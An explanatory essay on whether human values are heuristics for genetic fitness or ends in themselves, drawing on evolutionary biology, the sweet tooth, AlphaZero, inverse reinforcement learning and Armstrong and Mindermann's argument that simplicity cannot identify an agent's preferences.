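# Are complex human values heuristics for a simple underlying objective?

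## The question and the terms it needs

People value many things, including food, friendship, knowledge, beauty, fairness and a good reputation. Natural selection, which produced people, is much simpler. Gene variants that leave more copies of themselves become more common. Philosophers, biologists and researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people want) disagree about how these two facts are related. People's values may be rules of thumb that serve the spread of genes, in which case the objective is simple and only the rules are complicated. Or these values may be what people ultimately want, and the spread of genes only explains how people came to want them.

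The taste for sugar is a small example that illustrates most of the difficulty. *The Human Sweet Tooth* (Reed and McDaniel, 2006) reports that babies show pleasure at sweet food from birth, and that people everywhere like sweetness more than any other basic taste. Sugar carries calories, and sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so ancestors who sought out sweetness probably ate better and left more descendants. On this account, the liking for sugar is a simple rule for getting energy, and energy is a means to offspring. But the paper also notes that people may seek sweetness because it is pleasant and soothing, regardless of its effect on their nutrition. Someone who eats a chocolate after a large dinner doesn't need the calories. She eats it because it tastes good, and to her that is a complete explanation.

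### Why a trait exists and how it works

Biologists measure the spread of genes as inclusive fitness, which adds an organism's effects on its own offspring to its effects on its relatives' offspring, with the latter weighted by relatedness. A full sister shares half of a woman's genes by descent, so each extra child the sister has counts as one half. If the woman has one fewer child but her help lets her sister raise three more, her inclusive fitness changes by 3 × ½ − 1 = ½, and a gene that inclines people to give such help can spread.

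A selection criterion is whatever a process selects for, whether or not the things it selects represent or want it. Inclusive fitness is one example. When a farmer breeds cows for milk yield, milk yield is the selection criterion, even though the cows know nothing about it.

The biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished between the ultimate and proximate causes of a behaviour. Ultimate explanations are about why the behaviour exists, and proximate explanations are about how it works (Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West, 2011, *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*). The ultimate cause of the sweet tooth is that sweetness led our ancestors to safe calories. The proximate cause is that sugar touches receptor cells on the tongue, the cells turn the chemical signal into a nerve impulse, and the brain responds with pleasure. Both explanations are true.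 Laland and colleagues have questioned how useful Mayr's distinction still is, because organisms also change the environments that then select among them. But according to *Ultimate and proximate explanations of strong reciprocity*, both sides of that dispute agree that nobody should confuse the two kinds of explanation.

The ultimate cause of the sweet tooth does not imply that people secretly want descendants when they reach for a biscuit, though it is easy to confuse the cause with a motive. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, makes this argument in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*, on the website Read the Sequences. He compares a taste bud to a Phillips screwdriver. The screwdriver's designer meant it to turn screws, but that purpose was in the designer's mind and is not part of the tool, which will not reshape itself to fit a flat-head screw. Similarly, the taste bud's history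 includes ancestors who liked sugar and reproduced, but that history is not part of the taste bud. He concludes that organisms carry out their adaptations and do not maximise their fitness.

The comparison works well for taste buds but is less decisive for a whole person. Unlike a screwdriver, a person can plan and learn, so she might be pursuing something simpler than the list of things she says she wants.

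### Three readings of complex values

An end is something that an agent values for its own sake. Philosophers also call it an intrinsic value, and writers on AI call it a terminal value. A heuristic is a rule that usually serves some further goal with little effort but can fail to serve it, such as choosing the restaurant with the longer queue. Something can be both an end and a means. HKU's philosophy teaching page *Intrinsic values* gives the example of a person who values owning a dog both for its own sake and for company.

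In machine learning, a reward function is the rule that scores situations or actions and from which an agent learns. A policy is the full rule that maps the agent's situations to its actions. The blog post *Willpower, Human and Machine*, on Astral Codex Ten, makes nearly the same distinction in people. Evolution gave its author hunger, and he worked out for himself how to open the fridge and eat a slice of Swiss cheese. A reward function for hunger might need only one line, "food is good when the stomach is empty". The resulting policy has to cover how to use the fridge, when the shop is open, and why not to take food from a host's kitchen uninvited. A very short reward function can lead to a very long policy because the policy has to account for many facts about the world.

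The heuristics reading applies that pattern to human values as a whole. On this view, human values are complex means of pursuing a simple objective, usually fitness, and friendship or curiosity relates to fitness roughly as the fridge relates to hunger. The plainest defence of this view is *Uncategories and empty categories*, by PhilGoetz on the web forum LessWrong. He holds that human behaviour implements a utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) in which every terminal value concerns the frequency of gene variants. People had not heard of gene variants until recently, so nothing that a person thinks she values can be one of those terminal values. A commenter who defended the view added that the genetic objective stays fixed, whereas human preferences change with the environment and contradict one another, as heuristics would.

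The reading also has practical appeal because, if values are adaptations, evolutionary theory can identify the conditions in which they misfire. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes to define human values for AI systems on that basis. The sweet tooth is a standard example of a misfire. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, a craving that was useful when ripe fruit was scarce now leads to obesity and diabetes.

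Another reader of PhilGoetz's essay accepted most of his facts but drew the opposite conclusion. This reader argued that no brain can observe its own reproductive fitness, so it has to rely on proxies, and those proxies are therefore the human terminal values. The two disagree mainly about what makes something a value. For PhilGoetz, a value is the outcome on which selection acts, while his critic thinks it is what the mind itself consults when it chooses.

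The critic's position leads to the ends reading, on which human values are many irreducible ends, even though selection for fitness produced them. Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* describes how one criterion could produce many desires, including one for sexual pleasure, which comes whether or not the sex leads to children. Defenders of the ends reading often cite the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures seem to value for their own sake, which includes life, health, knowledge, beauty, love, just distribution, freedom, adventure and honour. LessWrong Wiki's *Complexity of value* concedes that much human activity can be compressed, since the desire to survive accounts by itself for innumerable actions and subgoals. On the ends reading, though, every such compression leaves something out.

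Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an entry in an online reference work on alignment, argues against the view that people want freedom only because it makes them happy. An agent with little power that cared only about happiness might well promote freedom, but a powerful agent with the same aim would produce more happiness by creating a large number of brains set to maximum happiness, without any freedom. Most people recoil from that outcome, which suggests that they value freedom for more than the happiness it brings. This is good evidence but not conclusive, since a defender of the heuristics reading can answer that the recoil is itself a heuristic, applied to a case far from any that shaped it.

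Both readings so far treat values as more or less finished products of selection. On the learned-ends reading, fairly simple innate rewards, together with rich experience, produce complex ends during a lifetime. For example, Berthoud, Morrison and colleagues (2021) explain in *Learning of food preferences* that omnivores such as rats and people start with a few biases, towards sweet and away from bitter, and learn most of their other preferences from flavours and from what the food does after they swallow it. Someone who first drank coffee for the sugar in it may come to like it black. She then likes the bitter drink for itself, even though her innate bias was against bitterness.

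### What "underlying objective" can mean

Part of the disagreement comes from the phrase "underlying objective", which can mean the criterion that selected the agent, a quantity the agent itself tracks, or what the agent would endorse on reflection. The answer for the sweet tooth is different under each meaning.

If "underlying objective" means the selection criterion, the objective behind the sweet tooth is fitness. People on every side accept this, and they can do so without accepting that fitness explains all of modern eating. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* cautions that ancestral scarcity does not fully explain unhealthy diets.

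Experiments can show what an animal tracks, and researchers have worked this out in some detail in mice. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that mice given a choice between sugar and an equally sweet, calorie-free sweetener came to prefer the sugar within 48 hours. They did so because sugar in the gut triggers signals that travel along the vagus nerve to the brain, which the sweetener does not trigger. When experimenters silenced the nerve cells involved, the mice no longer developed the preference, though they were as attracted to sweetness as before. *Gut–brain circuits for fat preference* notes that mice without sweet receptors can still acquire a strong preference for sugar.

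A mouse therefore tracks at least two quantities, sweetness on the tongue and sugar in the gut, and the gut signal is the better guide to energy. The gut signal is still only a proxy for energy, because the same nerve cells also respond to 3-OMG, a sugar the body cannot metabolise, and nothing in the circuit measures offspring. It is less certain how far this applies to people, because the evidence comes mostly from rodents, and *Do Nonnutritive Sweeteners Alter Appetite and Food Preferences in Children?* warns that this evidence does not establish how children choose their food.

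Asking what a person endorses on reflection leads to yet another answer. After explaining where his liking for chocolate came from, Yudkowsky writes that he still thinks it tastes good and only wishes it were less harmful. He would accept a redesign of the chocolate or of his own biochemistry, keeping the pleasure and getting rid of the consequences. A person who wanted the pleasure for the sake of the calories would do the reverse. Someone else might prefer to lose the sweet tooth altogether.

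So human values may be heuristics in one sense but not in another. A taste for sweetness is a heuristic for fitness if we are asking what natural selection favored, and a passable heuristic for energy if we are asking what the gut detects. Neither answer makes it a heuristic to a person who knows all this and still wants the taste.

### The correction test

A beginner at chess learns to keep her queen because it is the strongest piece, but sometimes a player can force checkmate by giving the queen away. A player who sees such a sacrifice makes it, which shows that she was keeping the queen in order to win. The correction test is whether an agent, like this player, drops a behaviour when it learns that the behaviour no longer serves the supposed objective.

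The test relies on Yudkowsky's point in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that the value of a means depends on beliefs about facts. If a man wants to give his sister penicillin to save her life, but then comes to believe that penicillin causes pneumonia, he will stop wanting to give it to her but still want to save her life.

A chess program is a harder case than the beginner. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on terminal values describes a simple program that tries to maximise the value of its pieces three turns ahead. The entry treats piece value as a means to the program's implicit terminal value, which is winning. If a queen sacrifice would win on the fifth turn, the program keeps its queen and may lose, and it will keep its queen again in the same position. By the correction test, winning was the programmer's objective, and the program's only objective is piece value.

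Human taste looks more like the program than like the beginner. LessWrong's *Adaptation executors* observes that if taste maximised fitness, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful, which they do not. The body does make some corrections like this. Berthoud and colleagues report good evidence that animals defend their intake of salt and protein, weak evidence for carbohydrates, and little or none for fat. Reed and McDaniel report that a liking for sweetness grows stronger when less glucose is available in the blood. These corrections all move the body towards some particular state, which is a much more specific target than the number of one's descendants.

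The test can mislead in both directions. A person who eats a fourth biscuit knowing that it is bad for her may be acting only from a habit she cannot break, not pursuing an end, so we should also ask whether she would be glad to lose the craving. Giving something up also doesn't prove that it was only a means. Yudkowsky imagines that saving his sister would cause a black hole to swallow the Earth. He would not save her because something else outweighs her life, but he still values her life as more than a means.

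Thought experiments help here because they can hold everything else fixed. Biodiversity is useful to people in many ways, so Gloor (2015), in *Means and Ends*, considers a rare species of rodent whose existence has no further consequences. Anyone who would still mind losing the species values biodiversity for more than its uses.

### Why the answer matters for AI

These distinctions connect to AI through description length, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces an object (also called its Kolmogorov complexity). The first million digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few lines can print them all. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than the record itself.

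The complexity argument is that aligning an AI system is hard because human values have a large description length. No short instruction can capture them, so the system has to get the missing information some other way. Showing that a short rule such as fitness generated all human values, as a short rule generates the digits of pi, would not necessarily refute this argument. A rule for how people came to have their values need not be a rule for what they want done. For example, very few people would be pleased with an AI system that set out to spread human genes.

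## Can behaviour be split into a goal and the means of pursuing it?

Defenders of the heuristics reading hold that the objective is simple and that the complexity of human values lies in the policy, the means of pursuing it. Chess programs show that such a split is possible, because their programmers state the objective explicitly. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the reward for chess as 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. Given only that reward and the rules of the game, DeepMind's AlphaZero program learned by playing against itself and became stronger than any human player.

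### A short reward and a long policy

AlphaZero learned to play chess without being told that a queen is worth more than a pawn. Its neural network, a mathematical function with many millions of adjustable numbers, gives each position an evaluation between −1 and 1. The numbers start out random, and as the program plays, training adjusts them so that the evaluations come closer to the reward, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Leaving draws aside, an evaluation of 0.6 then corresponds to winning four games in five from that position, since 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The reward fits in a line of code, while the trained network takes up millions of bits and its evaluations depend on details such as an exposed king or a pawn that nothing can stop.

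An equation that Rawat and Rust trace to the mathematician Richard Bellman explains how so much can grow out of so little:

V(s) = maxₐ [ r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

V(s) is the value of situation s, and r(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking action a there. The sum runs over every situation s′ that might follow, each weighted by its probability p, and β makes later rewards count for less. In chess, the immediate reward is zero for every move that does not end the game, so an earlier position gets all its value from the positions it leads to, and ultimately from the result. If the programmers swapped the signs of the rewards for winning and losing, a change of two characters, and trained the program again, its evaluations would be completely different.

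It is less obvious whether these evaluations are preferences or only calculations. During training they are forecasts of the game's result. If the network gives 0.6 to a lost position, the evaluation is wrong, and further training will tend to lower it. Nothing that happens in a game could show that the reward for winning was wrong in this way.

During a game the distinction is harder to draw. AlphaZero searches ahead, using the real result where a line of play reaches the end of the game and the network's evaluation everywhere else. Suppose someone changes the reward so that the checkmated player wins, but leaves the trained network alone. Near the end of a game, the program would start steering towards its own checkmate. In the opening it would still guard its king, and would keep doing so in every later game unless training resumed. An evaluation is a means while something keeps correcting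 it against the reward, but it works much like an end once the correction stops.

Natural selection corrects innate human dispositions only over generations, so with respect to fitness, a living person resembles the network after training has ended. But her brain's own rewards keep training her all her life. The same taste could therefore be a calculation relative to those rewards and an end relative to fitness.

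Description length makes the claim that "the complexity lies in the policy" more exact. Write K(x) for the description length of x. Anyone who has the reward function R, the planner p (the procedure that turns a reward function into a policy, including any biases) and a description of the environment M can compute the policy π. Apart from a small overhead, therefore:

K(π) ≤ K(R) + K(p) + K(M)

For AlphaZero, everything on the right is small. The rules of chess and the learning procedure take some pages of code, so a fairly short program could reproduce the trained evaluations by playing all the training games again, provided the random choices came from a known seed. The millions of bits are the space the evaluations take up once computed, like the printed digits of pi. A person's environment has no such short description, so we can't infer anything about the length of R from the length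 of a human policy alone.

### Inferring a reward function from behaviour

We can't look up a person's reward function as we can AlphaZero's. Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring it from behaviour, and most methods assume that the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They represent a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the person's policy π, so p(R) = π. Any pair that gives the right policy is compatible with the person's behaviour. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they suppose that she knows the environment and what the person would do in every situation, so watching more behaviour could not teach her anything.

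It helps to begin with an observer who also knows that the planner is perfectly rational. Even then, several reward functions fit. Imagine a perfect chess player who enjoys every turn that gains material, dislikes every turn that loses it, and at the end of the game pays back whatever balance of enjoyment remains. These extras add up to the same total however the game goes, so this player makes exactly the same moves as one who only wants to win. Rawat and Rust give the general rule. Take any function h of the situation (here, the balance of material) and change the reward to

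r(s, a) + β Σ p(s′ | s, a) h(s′) − h(s)

and the optimal behaviour stays the same. A value that looks like an end in itself can therefore appear in or vanish from the description without any change in what the agent does.

Experiments can remove this ambiguity. The extra enjoyment of an action depends on what the action leads to in the present environment, so the two players will start to behave differently if the same actions begin to have other consequences. Rawat and Rust cite a proof by Cao and colleagues that observing a rational agent in two sufficiently different environments is enough to identify its rewards, up to a constant that doesn't affect its choices. They also describe an experiment in which Fu and colleagues disabled two legs of simulated four-legged robots. A robot trained to imitate good walking failed completely, while one that could learn from a recovered reward function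 developed a new crawling gait.

But people are not perfectly rational, and an observer who doesn't know a person's reward function usually doesn't know her planner either. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward function it is given. All of a person's behaviour is therefore compatible with a reward for spreading her genes, for knowledge and beauty, or for collecting string.

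This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to help her. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by regret, the gap between the reward a person could have had and the reward she gets. They use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever a helper does, the regret under some reward function is at least half of the worst possible. Her behaviour is compatible with every reward function, so the helper cannot use it to rule that one out. Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's point that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be the case without a further premise.

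### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several explanations that fit the evidence, and they usually choose among them by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the planner that ignores its input, even though that planner seems contrived. They measure simplicity by description length.

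They begin with a lower limit. A computer that has a compatible pair can get the policy by applying p to R, which takes only a few more bits of program. So no compatible pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. They then construct three pairs directly from the policy, each with only a few bits added:

- An indifferent planner returns the policy whatever the reward is, and the reward is zero everywhere. On this description the person wants nothing and simply acts.
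- A greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- An anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. She dislikes everything she does and does it anyway.

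Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. All three are within a few bits of the lower limit, so a preference for short descriptions gives no strong reason to reject any of them.

Another construction takes a planner and reward function that most people would find reasonable, reverses the sign of the reward function, and adds a step to the planner that reverses the sign of whatever it receives. The two changes cancel out, so the behaviour stays the same, and the description is hardly any longer. If a woman looks after her children fairly well, the explanation that she hates them and keeps failing to harm them is therefore almost as simple, measured by length of description, as the explanation that she loves them.

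These results depend on the programming language, since a contrived language could use the single symbol "0" for any pair its designer chose. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the results to languages in which operations such as reversing a sign take little code. Occam's razor still fails when it counts running time as well as length, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy.

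Looking for the shortest reward function while ignoring the planner's length also fails, which matters because much of the heuristics reading's appeal comes from its short objective. The shortest reward function is the empty one, so anyone who prefers fitness to a long list of ends only because fitness is shorter should conclude that people want nothing. Looking for the shortest planner instead makes everything a person does an end. Defenders of the heuristics reading and of the ends reading would reject both conclusions, so both sides must be relying on something besides brevity.

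Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, so that applying the razor would rule it out. They mainly point to how detailed human biases are. In experiments on anchoring, for example, irrelevant numbers such as the last digits of a social security number changed what people were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to capture such details across all of life. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person from one occasion to another, so any particular pair includes many choices that the policy does not determine.

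### One policy under two readings

An example shows how the same behaviour can fit both readings. A woman dining with friends can eat a dessert or decline it, and she eats it whether she is hungry or full. The numbers below are invented, and declining is always worth 0.

| Situation | What she does | Value of eating if fitness is the reward | Value of eating if she has many ends |
|---|---|---|---|
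| Hungry | Eats | +1 | taste 2 + company 1 + health 1 = +4 |
| Full | Eats | −1 | taste 2 + company 1 − health 2 = +1 |

We can describe her as a biased fitness maximiser, with the short reward function in the third column and a faulty planner that always chooses as if she were hungry. We can also describe her as an unbiased agent with many ends, using the longer reward function in the fourth column and a planner that picks the better action. Both descriptions give the same policy, but the first puts the complexity in the planner and the second puts it in the reward function.

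The difference matters to a friend who wants to help her. If she is a biased fitness maximiser, he should take the dessert away when she is full, which raises her result from −1 to 0. If she has many ends, the same act lowers her result from +1 to 0.

The correction test can be good evidence for one description over the other, but only together with an assumption about which planners are plausible, such as that a planner able to correct an error easily will usually do so. Suppose the friend explains that the dessert does nothing for her fitness, and she eats it anyway. This fits the many-ends description, but it also fits a planner that chooses as if she were hungry whatever anyone tells her. If she puts down her spoon instead, she could be a fitness maximiser with a correctable bias, or someone with many ends whose concern for health grew stronger when the friend reminded her of it. The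 test can't decide between the descriptions alone because the theorem covers her whole policy, including how she responds to the explanation.

The example also shows a problem with the heuristics reading. One quirk in the planner is enough to explain a fondness for dessert. But if fitness is the reward behind a whole human life, the planner has to turn fitness into a love of music, grief for a dead friend and anger at unfairness to strangers. If it uses a separate rule for each, the list of things people value has only moved into the planner and is as long as before. The heuristics reading gives a shorter description only if some compact process generates those rules, as AlphaZero's training generates its evaluations.

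### Does the argument also rule out physics?

Critics of Armstrong and Mindermann have replied that Occam's razor may be sufficient. They compare the problem to physics, where laws act on initial conditions to produce the history of the world, much as a planner acts on a reward function to produce a policy. That history also has degenerate explanations, such as an empty initial state and a law that lists every event. But few people think this prevents physicists from using the razor, because the true laws and initial conditions are probably the shortest way to generate the history.

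The same could be true of people. Each degenerate pair contains the policy. If the shortest description of a person's policy consists of her real planner and real reward function, then each degenerate pair contains the real pair plus a little extra, and the razor will reject it. The intricacy of human bias shows that the reasonable pair is long, but this possibility requires only that nothing shorter produces the same behaviour.

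The answer to the critics is that the reasonable pair contains more information than the policy. Someone who has the pair can work out how far the person falls short of her own goals in every situation. The pair must therefore take longer to describe than the policy, unless some simple rule extracts those shortcomings from her behaviour, and nobody has found such a rule. The critics respond that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest description of the policy already includes the real planner and reward function, specifying the pair adds no length.

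Neither side can settle this by calculation, because no general procedure computes the length of the shortest program for an object. The critics seem right that the conjecture is unproven. The reversed pair is harder for them to answer. The usual conversion from description length to probability halves the probability for each extra bit. If the two changes of sign add ten bits, the woman who hates her children is about a thousand times less probable than the one who loves them (2¹⁰ = 1,024). But a different choice of programming language can easily add or remove ten bits, which is enough to erase that difference.

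Physics also differs in needing little from a theory beyond correct predictions of every event, including the outcomes of experiments that nobody performs. Someone who could predict everything a person would do would still have to decide which parts of that behaviour to help with and which to treat as mistakes.

People do seem to favour simple explanations when they judge motives. Suppose a man says that he cares about the poor, but he gives little, gives only where others can see it, and never asks whether the money does any good. Concern for the poor can explain this only with a series of excuses, while a wish to look generous explains it without any, so most people would conclude that he wants the reputation. Arguments for the heuristics reading often have the same form, replacing many professed objectives with one hidden one. But the judgement about this man also assumes that people usually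 take obvious steps towards what they want. On that assumption, fitness is a less plausible hidden objective than reputation, since many people know roughly how they could have more descendants and don't try to.

### What added assumptions can identify

Researchers have since mostly studied which assumptions make the problem solvable and what happens when those assumptions are wrong. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reviews several discouraging results. Skalse and Abate showed that an observer with the wrong model of the planner almost always infers the wrong reward function. Hong and colleagues found that, where actions vary continuously, an arbitrarily small error in the model can cause an almost arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward. A roughly correct theory of human bias might therefore still give a badly wrong account of human values.

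Schwarzer and colleagues train a network to infer rewards from behaviour, using tasks where the reward is already known, so they don't have to model the planner. The method came close to the maximum score on an earlier benchmark of flawed behaviour. On simulated robot tasks, it recovered rewards from even very bad demonstrations, as accurately as the demonstrations allowed. It requires new behaviour to come from the same distribution as the training examples, and someone has to supply the known rewards. An experimenter knows the reward for a robot arm reaching for an object because they chose it, but whoever labelled examples of whole human lives would first have to decide whether people want fitness or many different things.

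Reasoning in the other direction, from a known reward to a planner, runs into the same difficulty. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues assumed that a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. With the reward fixed, the researchers could infer what the servers believed about their own chances, and they traced poor choices of serve to distorted beliefs. A biologist who fixes fitness as the reward can use the same method to attribute every childless marriage to a bias. Fixing the reward is reasonable in tennis because the players have agreed to try to win, but with human values, the two readings disagree about what the reward is.

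Armstrong and Mindermann consider a more careful version, in which apparent biases are the best use of limited thinking in ancestral environments. This would give an observer some independent knowledge of human planners. They object that this approach would be extremely difficult in practice and assumes human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. They call that assumption certainly false but don't argue for this, so a defender of the heuristics reading needn't take their word for it.

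Narrower questions about motives are sometimes easier to answer. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) divides an agent's motives into what it wants for itself and how much weight it gives to others. Even an observer who knows those weights cannot work out what each agent wants for itself from a single group. Seeing the agents in several different groups removes the ambiguity, and under the same conditions it does so even if the observer doesn't know the weights. A similar design could help to show whether someone who is generous to her sister would be equally generous to an unrelated friend, but it would not show whether her concern is an end or a rule that serves her genes.

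Rawat and Rust conclude that, for people in general, inferring rewards requires strong prior assumptions, which are often hard to check. They also find relatively little work on agents who reason imperfectly, although AlphaZero's success against human players is evidence that people do.

### What could separate the readings

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that human preferences are unknowable. People judge each other's motives all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. The heuristics and ends readings need them too, and defenders of each reading can at least state theirs.

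One possible assumption is that a person's planner stays much the same when her circumstances change. Contraception, abundant food and sperm banks have changed the consequences of old behaviours, as the disabled legs did for the robots. If fitness is people's reward and their planners are reasonably flexible, they should find new ways to increase it. If people instead keep to the old behaviours and ignore the new options, fitness is a less plausible reward. The same facts count less against fitness if human planners are very rigid.

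Another candidate is that people's considered statements about themselves are mostly true. Someone who says "I would exercise if I were more sensible" is distinguishing her goals from her failures to pursue them. Her statement is also behaviour, and she may be mistaken or trying to impress her listeners, so it counts as evidence only if we already assume she has some self-knowledge. Under that assumption, such statements quickly rule out the degenerate pairs, because hardly anyone claims to want nothing.

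Looking inside an agent can provide evidence about its goal that its policy does not. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting as though his were even stronger. Alice decides to call, matching his bet so that the two compare cards. She may want the money and expect to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose. These goals are opposites here, but they lead to the same action. Alice's decision procedure shows which one she has. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she wants to flatter him.

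This works only if an observer can tell which internal quantity represents the chance of winning. The observer can't rely on labels, which might be misleading in a program and don't exist in a brain. In the mouse experiments on sugar, researchers avoided this problem by silencing particular nerve cells, but the circuits behind a person's loyalty to a friend are much harder to isolate, and most of the evidence about them is less direct.

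## Models of why natural selection gives animals many goals

If behaviour alone cannot show whether a person wants descendants or many different things, it helps to ask what kind of mind natural selection would be likely to produce. People do not seem to want only to spread their genes and treat everything else as a means, although that is the simplest guess. An animal like that would eat only because food keeps it alive to breed, and it would lose interest in any food that didn't. Economists and biologists have asked why people care about anything except descendants, and most of their answers depend on how little an animal can know.

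### Built-in values instead of fixed responses

George Edgin Pugh, who headed a company that worked on computerised decision systems, developed an early answer in the 1970s. His *Values and the Theory of Motivation* (Pugh 1979) compares two designs for such systems. A stimulus-response system responds to each state of the world it recognises with a fixed action, as if looking it up in a table. What he calls a "value-driven decision system" uses a model of the world to predict the outcomes of several actions, scores each outcome, and carries out the action with the highest score. A table is enough for simple tasks, but in a varied environment it needs too many entries. Pugh thought brains had moved from the first design towards the second for the same reason engineers had.

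The scores have to come from outside the system. In a machine, the designer or user supplies them, since a machine that chose its own ultimate criteria would probably not serve the designer's purposes. According to Pugh, natural selection supplied the brain's scores as sensations such as pain, hunger, joy, pride and shame, which he calls primary values. They reach the conscious mind already attached to experience, much as colour does, so a person who burns her finger doesn't have to work out that the burn is bad. Ethical principles, habits and social norms are secondary values. People learn them as rules of thumb that tend to lead to good results, judged by the primary values, just as chess players learn what each piece is worth.

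On this account, primary values stand in for fitness, and secondary values stand in for primary ones. But a person can correct only the secondary values. If a strict principle keeps making her miserable, she can relax it. She has no such signal when pride stops helping her leave descendants. By the correction test, her principles are at least partly means, while pride and the avoidance of pain are ends.

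Pugh (1980), in *A Scientific Perspective on the Is/Ought Paradox*, uses a squirrel that stores nuts to show how an animal's motive can differ from the evolutionary purpose of its behavior. The squirrel may find a full hollow tree so pleasing that she won't touch the nuts until she is very hungry. Her motive would then be the pleasure of having a full tree, although storing nuts evolved because it provides winter food. Pugh admits that we can only guess at a squirrel's feelings.

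Pugh expected the list of innate values to be long, and he didn't think theory alone could predict what was on it. He also warned against looking for a fitness benefit in every activity, because one feeling can motivate many kinds of behaviour. The feelings that lead a girl to look after a baby also make her protective of a puppy. The enjoyment of music might be a by-product of a mechanism that encourages people to talk and learn language. In that case, the love of music would be a side effect of a heuristic for fitness rather than a heuristic itself.

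The philosopher David Spurrett (2018) has since argued more generally, in *The Descent of Preferences*, that the function of preferences is to make the selection of actions efficient. He defines a preference as an internal state that represents the expected value of an outcome or action, which an insect could have without any conscious desire. An animal at a waterhole has to weigh its thirst against the risk from predators and the chance to find food elsewhere. Its bodily signals may also be ambiguous, as they are with calorie-free sweeteners. Representing the value of each option helps the animal compare such different risks and benefits. Spurrett adds that the animal generally won't represent the overall goal that its choices serve. Efficiency alone would favour a complete and consistent set of preferences, but no organism has one, because representing value also takes resources.

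### Why selection did not produce a single goal

None of this yet explains why "more descendants" isn't the only value on the list. Yudkowsky argues in *Thou Art Godshatter* that an animal with this one goal is possible in principle, because with enough knowledge it wouldn't need any other drives. Some people object that it would starve without a separate drive to eat, but he replies that it would eat if it knew that starving would prevent it from having offspring. Similarly, it would explore without curiosity if it knew that exploring often brings unexpected benefits.

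Animals did not have that knowledge, and even people had no concept of natural selection until the nineteenth century. Our ancestors learned from rewards long before any of them could plan, and this kind of learning needs the reward to come soon after the behaviour. Eating sugary fruit in autumn may help an animal to store fat, survive the winter, mate in spring and have young in summer. An animal without foresight cannot learn to eat fruit from the arrival of young months later, but it can learn from a sweet taste a second later. Selection therefore favoured rewards that soon followed the behaviour and correlated with reproduction over the long run.

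When human ancestors became able to reason about distant consequences, they used this ability to get more of what they already found rewarding. *Thou Art Godshatter* describes this as a fairly simple change to an existing brain. Replacing all the old rewards with a single goal and knowledge of how to reach it would have required redesigning the whole system at once. A programmer can do that, but natural selection works through small modifications. Yudkowsky allows that a billion more years of selection might produce real fitness maximisers.

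On this view, our many goals are a historical leftover, because a better design exists but selection has not reached it. The economists' models support the stronger conclusion that even the best design available to selection would reward things other than offspring.

### Too few offspring to learn from

The economist Arthur Robson begins with choices that are new to the species. An animal can't inherit knowledge of which of two unfamiliar feeding grounds is better, so it has to try both. Economists call this a two-armed bandit problem, after a pair of slot machines with unknown payouts. *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (Robson, 2001) describes an experiment in which Krebs and colleagues gave great tits such a choice. The birds accepted less food at first to learn about both options, and their total came within 5 per cent of the theoretical maximum.

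In Robson's model, each option yields varying amounts of food, and each amount of food leads to an expected rate of offspring. An individual chooses between the options many times. If her pleasure in each amount of food matches the expected rate of offspring, she can maximise her total expected offspring with a simple rule of thumb. If she ignores the pleasure and counts her actual offspring, she will sometimes settle on the worse option, because she has too few offspring to judge by.

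An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose the eastern of two valleys has more food, and a child survives there with probability 0.6, compared with 0.4 in the west. One woman has two children in each valley, then settles where more of them survived, tossing a coin if the numbers are equal. She chooses the worse valley 35 per cent of the time, and by then she has already had four children. Another woman spends a hundred days in each valley, then settles where she ate well more often. If she eats well on 60 per cent of days in the east and 40 per cent in the west, she chooses the worse valley only about once in 500 times.

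Dinners are a good guide only because people in earlier generations who enjoyed the wrong amounts or kinds of food left fewer descendants. The surviving tastes therefore reflect the experience of a great many people. Robson compares these tastes to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to pieces and positions, which could come from a statistical analysis of many complete games. Pugh also uses the value of chess pieces as an illustration, but of rules that a person learns and can revise rather than of inherited pleasures.

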